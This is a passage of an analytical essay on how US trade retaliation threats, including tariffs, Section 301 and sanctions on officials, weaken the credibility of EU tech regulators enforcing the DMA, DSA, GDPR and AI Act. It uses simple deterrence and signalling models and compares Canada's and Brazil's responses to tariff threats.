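# Regulatory credibility when AI firms enjoy the protection of a powerful state

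## How a home government can shield a firm from a foreign regulator

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), fined Google €890 million for breaking EU competition rules for digital platforms, and a day later President Donald Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Under that threat, the Commission sought talks to calm the dispute (Euronews, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

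A firm's home government is the government of the state where the firm is based, and the firm can turn to it for help. If a foreign regulator takes enforcement action against the firm, the home government can retaliate against the regulator's country, its officials or its companies. The regulator then has to weigh the firm's breach against harm to people and industries unconnected to the case.

American complaints about European regulation long predate this dispute. In 2015, while the Commission was investigating Google and Facebook, Barack Obama said that Europe's response was sometimes a cover for protectionism. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, recounts how the Biden administration tried to dilute EU platform reforms even as it sought tighter rules at home. The second Trump administration has backed the complaints with economic pressure.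 Most of the recent evidence therefore concerns American firms, though any state with a large enough market, or with exports that others cannot easily replace, could apply similar pressure.

### Why credibility matters more than a single fine

Credibility is the degree to which firms expect a regulator to detect a breach and act on it, whatever the political consequences. A threat from a firm's home government mainly weakens the expectation that the regulator will act. The regulator may know exactly what the firm has done and still withhold its decision.

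The July fine shows why a firm's expectations about enforcement matter more than the amount it pays. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion in the previous year, so the fine of about $1 billion was less than one day's revenue. The law allowed a fine of up to 10% of turnover, or about $40 billion. The smaller fine hardly hurts the company by itself, but it changes conduct if Google and other firms conclude that a second breach will bring another, larger fine. Regulators also finish only a few large cases a year, while firms are constantly deciding how closely new products will follow the rules. They make those decisions before any investigator has looked, based on what they expect the regulator to do.

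Velliet argues that Europe should hold firm because any regulatory concession would undermine the EU's credibility and encourage instability. This is probably too strong, because regulators also drop weak cases and reduce fines for ordinary legal reasons, and firms know it. A concession damages credibility when firms attribute it to the home government's threats, and outsiders often cannot tell whether those threats caused it.

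### Four EU laws

Much of the conflict concerns four European laws, and they differ in who takes the decision.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), enforced by the European Commission, imposes competition duties on the largest platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. A company qualifies if it runs a core service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and had either EU sales of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the latest year. These figures come from *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes the law. Gatekeepers' duties include letting outside services work with their platforms and not favouring their own products in rankings. The Commission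 need not first prove that a firm dominates a market. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, which is why Washington says the law discriminates.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) alongside the DMA in July 2022, as the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* explains. The DSA governs how online platforms handle illegal content, how openly they explain their moderation and advertising, and how they deal with wider risks to society. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and national authorities supervise most of the others. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

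The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. National data protection authorities enforce it. For a multinational, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. For many American technology firms, that country is Ireland. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

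Under the AI Act, national authorities oversee most uses of artificial intelligence, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks and underlie chatbots. Those developers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

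The European Commission handles the decisive cases involving the largest platforms and the developers of general-purpose models, and it also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. A government that wants to link a fine to a tariff can therefore raise both with the same institution, and the commissioner responsible for trade has good reason to care about the timing of a competition decision. Ireland's data protection authority isn't responsible for trade policy, though it works in a country where American technology firms are large employers and taxpayers.

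### The February 2025 memorandum

President Trump set out the US government's general position in a memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties* (2025). The policy is to respond with tariffs and other action to any foreign "fine, penalty, tax, or other burden" that is discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to move significant funds or intellectual property from American companies to a foreign government or its favoured domestic firms.

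The memorandum then directs the United States Trade Representative (USTR), who leads American trade negotiations, to decide whether to reopen investigations into digital services taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. These taxes apply to the revenue, not the profit, that large digital companies earn in a country. The memorandum also orders a review of whether EU or British rules push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech, and tells the USTR to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign taxes and regulations that harm them disproportionately.

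The document puts every foreign regulator on notice before any investigation begins, although it imposes no tariff by itself, operates within existing law and gives no company a right to demand retaliation in court. Its terms are broad, requiring officials who choose a response to consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies. A regulator that negotiates a change of conduct instead of imposing a fine may still have imposed a "burden" in that sense. The administration also decides what counts as disproportionate.

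### Section 301 and the Supreme Court ruling

The administration needs a statute to turn the policy into a tariff. Since early 2026 it has mainly relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other measures against foreign practices that the USTR finds unfair to American commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) sets out the procedure.

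1. The USTR opens an investigation on its own initiative or after a petition. Any interested person may file one, and the USTR must decide within 45 days whether to take it up. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.
2. At the start it must ask the foreign government for consultations. If these fail and a trade agreement covers the dispute, it must go through that agreement's own settlement procedure.
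3. It invites written comments and offers a public hearing. A committee of staff from several departments reviews the record and recommends a course.
4. It makes a determination, normally within 12 months where no trade agreement is at issue. If the practice breaks a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce, the USTR must respond. If the practice is merely "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens commerce, the USTR may choose whether to respond.
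5. It acts. It can impose tariffs or other import restrictions, suspend trade concessions, or sign a binding agreement under which the foreign government ends the practice or pays compensation. The measures lapse after four years unless someone asks for them to continue and the USTR reviews the case.

A complaint about European platform law would most naturally fall under the discretionary branch in the fourth step. ITIF points out that a practice can be "unreasonable" under the statute if it is unfair and inequitable, even if it breaches no international obligation. The EU could therefore lose even if it complied with every trade rule it has signed. The complainant must show some credible injury, but does not have to meet the "material injury" standard in other American trade laws.

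A Section 301 investigation by the USTR can take many months. The USTR opened one into the prices Germany pays for medicines on 18 June 2026, began taking comments on 25 June, closed them on 10 August and scheduled the hearing for 22 September, according to a client note from the law firm Thompson Hine, *USTR Launches Section 301 Investigation into Germany's Underpayment for Pharmaceutical Products* (2026). That investigation was still open in November. Another, into Brazil's digital trade and other practices, ran for eleven months before the USTR reached a finding. The USTR can move much faster when it wants to. Its inquiry into whether 60 economies keep out goods made with forced labour began in March 2026 and ended in June, and tariffs of 10% to 12.5% followed in July.

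Until February 2026 the president had a quicker way to impose tariffs, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a declaration of emergency but no hearing and no investigation of the particular country's conduct. Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world, but that month the Supreme Court ruled that the Act gave the president no authority for these tariffs. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% import tax under Section 122 of the Trade Act and turned to Section 301 for more durable tariffs. In March the USTR opened the forced-labour case and a second one on excess industrial capacity, which covers 16 economies including the EU. The USTR had said that such cases would address issues "at the heart of the President's reciprocal tariff program" (Thompson Hine, *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations into the Acts, Policies, Practices*,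 2026).

The ruling changed the threat to foreign regulators more than it reduced it. A tariff that punishes a single fine now needs a notice, a hearing and a written finding, all of which give opponents material for a lawsuit. After Trump's July announcement, Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new investigation would take months and that importers and others had already begun to challenge the latest tariffs. Trump described his post as notice of an immediate investigation, but more than three months later it had not formally begun. The Congressional Research Service's list of Section 301 cases since 2025, updated on 2 November 2026, contains none on EU digital rules.

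That gap is only a partial reason to discount such announcements. A government can also apply pressure through tariffs that officially concern something else. In November 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the EU would have to relax its technology rules if it wanted relief from steel and aluminium tariffs, as Velliet reports. In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU. The Korea Times (2026) noted that his office was running Section 301 investigations against all three at the time. Of the office's open cases involving those economies, only a petition against South Korea had digital regulation as its stated subject.

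### Levers other than tariffs

Tariffs apply to goods, but the United States sells Europe far more digital services than it buys, so to retaliate in kind the USTR has threatened European companies that sell services in the United States. On 16 December 2025 it accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" and named nine firms that might face fees or restrictions. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP, the French AI developer Mistral and the logistics group DHL among them, and TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax* lists Siemens and Spotify.

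The companies Washington threatens do not make the decisions it objects to, although Spotify's 2019 complaint did lead to one of them, the Commission's €1.8 billion fine on Apple in March 2024. The threats still give these companies a reason to press their own governments for leniency, and a French case suggests that this can work. When the French parliament considered a higher digital services tax in late 2025, members of Congress threatened "aggressive retaliatory action". Wine and spirits producers, who expected to bear the tariffs, campaigned against the increase and enclosed the American legislators' letter with their own to the deputy responsible. According to a Radio France investigation cited by Velliet, France dropped the increase because of American pressure.

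Other measures target individual officials. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against online disinformation from entering the United States. Financial sanctions are harsher, since they freeze a person's assets and deter banks from dealing with them. The US Treasury imposed them in July 2025 on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered platforms to block accounts, and lifted them that December. The House Judiciary Committee compelled nine platforms to hand over their correspondence with foreign regulators, then published reports that named Commission staff who enforce the rules and gave their email addresses. Publishing a report takes a government little effort, but the prospect of being named may make a civil servant hesitate to sign a letter to a company.

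A home government can also take its firm's side in court, as has happened in the dispute over the DSA fine on the social network X. It can also withhold something the other country needs. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip sales for countries with "discriminatory" digital taxes or rules, The Hill reported. European data centres depend on processors from Nvidia and AMD, so limits on chip sales would directly affect countries that want their own AI industry. In March 2026 the Commerce Department considered requiring permits for AI chip exports worldwide, but it appears to have shelved the plan.

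Washington has already used several of these measures, but has so far only threatened the fees on European service companies and the limits on chip sales. Velliet finds it difficult to measure what each one achieves alone, and quotes a European diplomat who thinks their force comes from their combination and unpredictability. That seems plausible, since a finance ministry can estimate the cost of a 10% tariff and plan for it much more easily than it can plan for a list of measures that may or may not follow a fine.

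### How a firm sets retaliation in motion

A firm can seek its government's help informally or formally. It can report a foreign rule to USTR through the memorandum's reporting process, or it can file a Section 301 petition, which the agency must answer within 45 days. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists a petition over South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. ITIF has urged a petition against the DMA if talks with Brussels fail.

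Lobbying on both sides of the Atlantic makes it easier for a home government to shield its firms. Large platforms have raised their lobbying spending in the EU by 33.6% since 2023, and in the first half of 2025 they met Commission representatives more than once a day on average, according to Velliet. Most American technology companies support deregulation, with a few exceptions such as the AI developer Anthropic. Meta and X object most loudly to the DSA, while others care more about the DMA, the GDPR and the AI Act, which cost them more.

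On 21 July 2026, two days before the Google fine, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking for action against European technology rules, including trade investigations, as Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*. They were targeting the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. In *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301 to Counter the EU* (2026), ITIF presented the president's announcement as following from that letter. A Google spokesperson said the company appreciated "the engagement by the administration and U.S. government".

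No public document shows that Google asked for the tariff threat. The White House had committed itself to such responses 17 months earlier for its own reasons, including tax revenue, free speech and competition with China. A firm with a sympathetic government may not need to ask for protection. Whether it asks makes little difference to the regulator, which faces the threat either way.

Washington does not regard this as shielding lawbreakers. On the day of the fine, Greer argued that the EU's penalties on Google alone added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget, and that two other recent measures under the DMA amounted to forced technology transfer. "But a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire", he said in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). The Commission replies that gatekeepers have duties to the businesses and consumers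 who depend on them, whoever owns the platform. The two sides could settle the question of fairness by changing the law. A ceasefire is harder for a regulator to grant, because it means suspending enforcement during negotiations, and the firms under investigation would know that enforcement had stopped at Washington's request.

### Three ways to enforce under a threat

A regulator that does not want to stop can still choose how visibly to proceed. Its main options differ in whether it says in advance what it will do and whether it publishes a finding of breach and a penalty. Outsiders can often determine both from announcements and published decisions.

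| Strategy | Says in advance what it will do? | Publishes a finding and a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic ambiguity | No. It neither promises nor rules out a penalty, and leaves its timing and size open. | Not while the ambiguity lasts. |
| Quiet enforcement | Yes, but mainly to the firm: it names the changes that would close the matter. | No. It works through information requests, talks and undertakings. |
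| Public confrontation | Yes, in public. | Yes, or it imposes a ban, and it defends the decision openly against the home government. |

An undertaking is a firm's promise to a regulator or court to change its conduct, given in place of a contested decision. When the regulator announces one, outsiders can see that quiet enforcement has taken place. Until then, they may hear nothing, just as they would if the regulator had given up. The best evidence in that case is whether the firm has altered the product, withdrawn the feature or stopped using the data, and whether it did so only in the regulator's country.

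A regulator can change strategy during a case. For example, it may leave a firm uncertain for two years and then publish a fine without warning. It may also announce a penalty and never impose it, which is probably worst for credibility because every firm can compare the announcement with what followed.

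## A simple model of deterrence under the threat of retaliation

Suppose a firm cares only about money and breaks a rule whenever it expects to come out ahead. Let p be the firm's own estimate of the chance that it will have to pay a penalty, F the size of the fine and G the gain from the breach. Breaking the rule does not pay if

p × F ≥ G

With a gain of €300 million and a likely fine of €1 billion, the firm complies if it estimates p to be 0.3 or higher. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

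Credibility enters the model through the probability p, which is the chance that the regulator finds the breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If a firm expects the regulator to detect 80% of breaches and act on half of those, p is 0.4. If pressure from the firm's home government cuts the chance of action from a half to a quarter, p falls to 0.2.

Nizza and Poncibo (2024) built a fuller model of the EU's very large antitrust fines that adds the cost of compliance and the firm's aversion to risk. A cautious board will comply at a lower p than the simple condition requires, because it dislikes a small chance of an enormous loss. The condition also leaves out lawsuits from competitors and the cost of redesigning a product under orders, both of which effectively increase F. These refinements change the point at which a breach becomes worthwhile, but a fall in p still makes breaches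 more attractive.

### The case for higher fines

In March 2025 the Commission was about to decide its first DMA cases, and many observers expected it to keep any fines modest to avoid provoking Washington. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, argued for large fines in *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2025). If p, the probability of being fined, falls, then the fine F has to rise to keep p × F above the gain from breaking the rules. Drivers who expect regular patrols will pay for parking even if the fine is small, but if they rarely see a warden, only a large fine will persuade them.

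Beyond this arithmetic, the argument depends on the claim that Washington will use almost any fine as a pretext for retaliation. Bruegel thought President Trump would probably find a fine of €300 million as unacceptable as one of €2 billion, since his administration considers the whole EU rulebook unjust and has no procedure for judging whether a particular fine is fair. If so, a smaller fine would weaken deterrence without averting retaliation.

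A Commission that wanted to avoid retaliation would do better to look for fewer breaches. It has wide discretion over inspections and information requests, but much less over a breach that has already come to light, because others can sue it for failing to act. National authorities can also choose not to investigate, since they may open DMA investigations to help the Commission but don't have to. This lowers p, so the fines for the breaches that are found would have to be higher still.

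The law limits how far this can go. For example, a firm with a turnover of €20 billion might stand to gain €0.3 billion from a breach.

| Law | Maximum fine, as a share of turnover | Maximum fine for this firm | Lowest p at which the maximum deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% | €0.6bn | 0.5 |
| GDPR | 4% | €0.8bn | 0.375 |
| DSA | 6% | €1.2bn | 0.25 |
| DMA | 10% | €2bn | 0.15 |
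| DMA (repeat offence) | 20% | €4bn | 0.075 |

Only the ratio of gain to turnover matters here, so the last column applies to a firm of any size whose gain is 1.5% of its turnover.

If p drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the fine needed to deter this firm doubles from €0.75 billion to €1.5 billion. The maximum fines under the GDPR and the DSA would have been enough before the drop but are too small after it. The AI Act's maximum was already too small, and it could not deter the firm from pursuing a gain above €0.6 billion even if a penalty were certain. Bruegel's remedy is therefore available mainly under the DMA, the law it was about. Under the other laws, a regulator that has lost credibility can't make up for it with larger fines and has to raise p itself.

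Even under the DMA, there may be less room than the table suggests. *Guarding the Gates*, an analysis of the law from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumed a 10% probability of a fine. If that assumption is right, the maximum fine for a first offence deters only gains of up to 1% of turnover.

The Commission's first DMA fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, were relatively small. Bruegel's *How does current DMA enforcement affect digital market competition* conceded that they can be defended on the ground that the Commission wants compliance more than revenue. That defence is reasonable if the two companies comply, but the fines do little to deter other firms, which see a low F and have been given no reason to think p is high.

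### What the regulator has to weigh

So far p has simply fallen. To see why, and whether firms are right to lower it, one has to look at the choice from the regulator's side. The regulator gains by enforcing if

V + C > (r1 − r0) × L

V is the value of the remedy in the current case, such as lower prices or safer products. C is the value of being believed in later cases. L is the loss from retaliation. The probability of retaliation is r1 if the regulator enforces and r0 if it does not.

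Let V be €2 billion, C €3 billion and L €20 billion. Enforcement is then worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of retaliation by less than 5/20, or 0.25. A regulator that ignores later cases sets C at zero, and its threshold falls to 2/20, or 0.1. In this example, more than half the benefit of enforcement comes from its effect on future breaches. Officials can easily neglect that effect because the remedy and the retaliation both arrive while they are in office, while much of C goes to their successors and to regulators in other countries that face the same firms.

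People tend to overlook r0, the risk that a country faces tariffs even if it drops its case. Those tariffs may be over steel, medicines or a trade deficit, so only the extra risk from enforcing should count against enforcement. If r1 is 0.5 and r0 is 0.1, the expected extra loss is €8 billion and the regulator gives way. If r1 stays the same but r0 is 0.4, the extra loss is €2 billion and the regulator enforces. A home government that punishes countries whether or not they enforce therefore has little leverage over them. To extract a concession, it must also convince the other country that conceding will bring relief. *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (Drezner 2026) lists a well-defined demand and low expectations of future conflict among the conditions for successful coercion. The dispute over EU digital rules largely fails to meet either condition.

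The record of US tariff threats suggests a possible value for r1. Bloomberg's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026) reported 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between the November 2024 election and late January 2026. The administration had followed through on about a quarter of them and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%. If every fine drew a threat and a quarter of the threats were carried out, r1 would be 0.25. The regulator that values its future credibility at €3 billion should then enforce if r0 is positive. The regulator that places no value on its credibility would still give way unless r0 were above 0.15.

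Two further findings make retaliation look less daunting. Bloomberg found that the threats Trump walked back tended to be the most attention-grabbing, so a large L usually comes with a smaller r1. The damage can also be much smaller than announced, as CSIS's *The Emperor’s Wardrobe Malfunction* observed of tariffs that came with long lists of exceptions. Foreign governments have learned to discount the threats, so the home government has a credibility problem too.

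### Why threats often work before anyone carries them out

The one-in-four figure is a seriously flawed guide for a regulator that intends to stand firm, because it makes defiance look safer than it is. Some of the threats counted as never carried out lapsed because the other country gave Washington something it wanted.

This is a known selection problem in research on sanctions. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. The sanctions actually imposed therefore fall mostly on countries that were never going to concede, and anyone who studies only those cases will wrongly conclude that sanctions fail.

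To test this, Drezner used American trade, labour and environmental disputes, where the law requires officials to make threats publicly. The trade cases came from Section 301, the statute that matters most for digital rules today. Of 86 cases between 1975 and 1994, 71 ended at the threat stage, and in 40 of those, or 56%, the other country made significant concessions. The United States imposed sanctions in the remaining 15 and won significant concessions in five, or 33%. With so few imposed sanctions, the difference between the two rates is not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient test. The difference is clearer across all 195 disputes, where the United States succeeded in 66.7% of the cases that stopped at a threat and 41.7% of those that went further. A concession counted as significant only if the country carried it out.

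The number of tariffs imposed over digital rules is a poor measure of how well the pressure works. If a regulator drops an investigation because of a threat, no tariff follows, and if it never opens the case because it fears a threat, there may be no threat to record either.

The theory behind these figures treats each government as a single rational actor. In its simplest form, with full information and demands that the parties can split, every threat succeeds and nobody imposes a sanction. Sanctions occur when the parties misjudge each other's resolve, or when the target fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. Both conditions apply in Europe. The EU has 27 governments with different exports at stake, so even its officials can't be sure how much pressure it will bear. It also expects further demands, so C includes the value of being believed by Washington as well as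 by firms.

Bruegel's assumption about the size of fines matters a good deal because, if r1 does not depend on F, the regulator can raise the fine without increasing the risk of retaliation. But Truth on the Market's *From Google Fines to French Wine*, a commentary on a law and economics blog critical of the DMA, describes Brussels as having spent two years testing how much Washington would tolerate. That suggests repeated or larger fines can exceed Washington's tolerance, and the February 2025 memorandum lists "disproportionate" penalties among its targets. Suppose a small fine raises the risk of retaliation by 0.15 and a very large one by 0.3. With the values above, the regulator would impose the small fine (an expected loss of €3 billion against a benefit of €5 billion) but not the large one (an expected loss of €6 billion). Firms can make the same calculation, and they will not fear a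 maximum fine that they don't expect the regulator to use. There is too little evidence to settle how much the size of a fine affects Washington's response, but Bruegel's "almost any fine" is the weakest step in an otherwise sound argument.

### How delay erodes belief

Firms can't observe V, C or the regulator's resolve. They see only what the regulator does, so when a decision is late they have to guess why.

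In this model, a regulator is either firm, meaning that it will enforce despite the pressure, or yielding. A company starts out 60% confident that the regulator is firm. A firm regulator still delays 30% of its decisions, for ordinary reasons such as a late expert report, while a yielding one delays 90%. When a decision is late, the probability that the regulator is firm and delays is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the probability that it is yielding and delays is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The company's confidence that the regulator is firm therefore falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or one third. A second delay lowers it to one seventh by the same calculation.

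This change in belief lowers p. Suppose a firm regulator eventually penalises 60% of breaches and a yielding one 5%. The company's estimate of p starts at 0.38 and drops to about 0.23 after one delay and about 0.13 after two. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the DSA's maximum fine is too small to deter a breach after one delay, and the DMA's 10% is too small after two, even though nobody has changed the law or announced a retreat.

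Credibility can recover. On these figures, a firm regulator is seven times as likely as a yielding one to decide on time, so a single punctual decision after the two delays raises the belief that the regulator is firm from one seventh to 7/13, or 0.54. This is close to the starting value, which suggests that a regulator with a poor record should care a great deal about its next visible decision.

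The damage depends on how much more often a yielding regulator delays than a firm one. If firm regulators were late 80% of the time, one delay would lower the belief that a regulator is firm only from 0.6 to 0.57. A complex antitrust case that always takes years therefore does little damage to credibility. A missed public deadline does much more, especially if it falls in the week of a trade negotiation. The example also treats each delay as independent, which overstates the damage if one slow court ruling has held up several cases. It also assumes that a regulator's character never changes, but a new commissioner or a new trade agreement can make the old record a poor guide.

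Strategic ambiguity therefore works only for a limited time. Leaving the timing and size of a penalty open keeps firms uncertain only while a resolute regulator would be about as likely to stay silent as a frightened one. Once the silence has lasted longer than the case can explain, firms conclude that the regulator is afraid to act.

### When ambiguity deters

The best-developed theory of deliberate ambiguity concerns weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. A large country must decide whether to attack. Some leaders of the large country would never attack and some always would. Others are opportunists, who attack if they discover that the small country is unarmed but hold back if they think it is armed and otherwise normal. Doubt is enough to deter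 some of the opportunists, so even an unarmed country gets some protection by refusing inspections.

In the model, armed countries keep quiet about their weapons, just as unarmed ones do. There is a small chance that the small country's leader is "crazy" and might pass weapons to terrorists, and showing the weapons could make the leader look like that type and bring on the attack. Without this risk, one would expect armed countries to show their weapons, and everyone to conclude that a country that refused inspections had none.

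The parallel with regulation is fairly close. Whatever happens, some firms will comply and a few will break the rules. Opportunists would break them if they knew the regulator would give way. A resolute regulator also has a reason to keep quiet, since publicly promising to fine an American company may provoke the retaliation the regulator hopes to avoid.

But doubt deters only if the small country arms itself often enough, and ambiguity likewise won't help a regulator that never fines anyone. Ambiguity also leads to mistakes. In the model, some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed. A firm might similarly bet on leniency, receive a large fine and call in its government, leaving everyone worse off than if the regulator had made its intentions clear from the start. Unlike weapons, a regulator's resolve can't be inspected, and firms can judge it only by the regulator's decisions.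 The model also ends after a single decision to attack or not, whereas a regulator faces new breaches every year and firms remember how it handled earlier ones.

Ambiguity is also attractive because two audiences may read it differently. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models American policy on Taiwan. In the model, when nobody can put a probability on American intervention, China holds back as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan spends on defence as if it would not. A regulator probably can't get a similar result, with the firm preparing for a fine while its home government sees nothing to retaliate against. China and Taiwan each prepare for the worst case, which is intervention for China and no intervention for Taiwan. A firm and its home government fear the same event, a penalty. If both prepare for it, the firm may well comply, but its government will also have a tariff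 threat ready.

### Private threats

If public threats provoke retaliation and saying nothing makes the firm doubt the regulator's resolve, the regulator can threaten the firm privately. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models diplomatic crises in which both sides have a domestic audience, and finds that a private threat can compel as well as a public one. The private threat is less credible, which is the usual objection to it, because nobody else will know if the side that made it backs down. But it is also easier to give way to, because a leader who does so doesn't face an angry public at home.

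Evidence from diplomacy gives this some support. In a survey experiment with American citizens, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) found that public and private threats both made a country look more resolved, with public threats only slightly more effective. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, which applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, argues that private messages can be clearer because officials struggle to pick out real signals from the many public statements. A letter that tells a company which setting to change can likewise be clearer than a commissioner's speech.

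Secrecy affects the regulator's condition mostly through r1. Suppose a private demand raises the risk of retaliation by only 0.05, while a public fine would raise it by 0.3. The expected loss is then €1 billion instead of €6 billion, and the €2 billion remedy alone justifies the demand. But C is much smaller, because other firms learn nothing from a settlement they never hear about. Quiet enforcement can therefore fix one product without changing p for other firms.

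In Kurizaki's model, two governments negotiate, and each can keep the talks private. A regulator, however, deals with a firm that can contact Washington whenever the regulator's demands become expensive. Congress can also compel platforms to hand over their letters from regulators, so the regulator can't count on secrecy even if the firm wants it. The talks stay private only as long as both the firm and its government find that useful.

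### Public commitment

A regulator that goes public is trying to make backing down more damaging to itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic explanation of why anyone would want to do this. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to concede.

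Published deadlines and findings make it somewhat harder for a regulator to back down, and legal duties to enforce make it harder still. A regulator with many cases can also argue that giving way to one company would mean giving way to all of them. Schelling noted that this argument works only if outsiders can see both the opening position and the outcome.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models crises between states. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and domestic audiences punish backing down more the longer the public confrontation has lasted. The leader who would be punished more is less likely to back down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this kind of commitment, called tying hands, from signals that cost money up front, such as mobilising troops. For a regulator, the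 nearest equivalent of mobilisation is hiring a large enforcement team before it has imposed any fines.

It isn't obvious who the audience would be in a regulatory dispute. Voters do not elect competition officials and seldom follow their cases, so the punishment for backing down would have to come from parliaments, courts and the companies that complained. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* notes that scholars still argue over how much even national leaders suffer for backing down. The American president seems to suffer little for withdrawing a tariff threat. By Fearon's logic, that should make him the side more likely to back down, but it also lets him issue threats freely.

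Commitment works if the other side sees it, can't get it undone and has not committed itself first. In Schelling's example, the seller could negotiate with the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A home government can similarly appeal over the regulator's head to a prime minister or the Commission president. If both sides commit before either notices the other's commitment, the regulator imposes the fine and the home government imposes the tariff.

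Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to act before the other side makes it. The February 2025 memorandum has largely closed off that option by threatening a response to fines that nobody has yet imposed. Schelling also recommended keeping subjects apart, since negotiators authorised to discuss only cheese and cars can't give in to a threat about some other tariff. A data protection authority with no say over trade is in roughly that position, but the Commission is not, because it handles both platform fines and tariffs.

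## Canada and Brazil: two replies to a tariff threat

In the summer of 2025 the United States threatened Canada and Brazil with tariffs within two weeks of each other, partly over how each country treated American technology companies. Canada withdrew its digital services tax two days after the threat. Brazil's government publicly refused to change its digital rules, and was still refusing in November 2026. These two cases are the closest recent history comes to a test of whether a country benefits from giving way, though the countries differ in ways that prevent a clean comparison.

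### The first round of threats, 2019 to 2021

Governments began to tax digital revenue because a company can earn a great deal from a country's users while recording its profit elsewhere. Britain, which has charged 2% since 2020, complained of a mismatch between where companies pay tax and where they create value, according to ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026). Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) lists rates of 3% in Italy and Spain and 7.5% in Turkey, among others. Washington objects that thresholds high enough to spare small firms leave mostly American companies to pay.

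France adopted a 3% digital services tax in 2019. The first Trump administration opened a Section 301 case, found the tax discriminatory, and announced 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2020 it opened cases against ten more trading partners, and by January 2021 it had found against six of them (Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom). In March the Biden administration kept open the threat of tariffs on those six while talks on a global tax agreement continued (USTR 2021). That June it ordered tariffs on about $2 billion of their goods and suspended them the same day.

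The United States never collected these tariffs. It cancelled them in return for the governments' promise to drop their taxes once the global agreement took effect. The agreement never took effect, so the European governments kept their taxes. Given this record, a Canadian finance minister could reasonably have expected a long dispute without tariffs.

### Canada withdraws its tax

The Canadian parliament passed the Digital Services Tax Act in June 2024. It taxed revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data at 3%. A company owed the tax if it had worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and earned more than C$20 million a year from these services in Canada. It paid only on the Canadian revenue above C$20 million. The parliamentary budget officer expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

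The tax also covered revenue from the start of 2022, with the first payment due on 30 June 2025. A company with C$1.02 billion of Canadian digital revenue each year would owe C$30 million a year, but its first payment would be C$90 million. Reports put the first bill for American companies at about US$2 billion. This was a poor design for a government expecting pressure, because it gave Washington a known date and a large sum to object to. Smaller payments from 2024 onwards would have established the tax before the second Trump administration took office.

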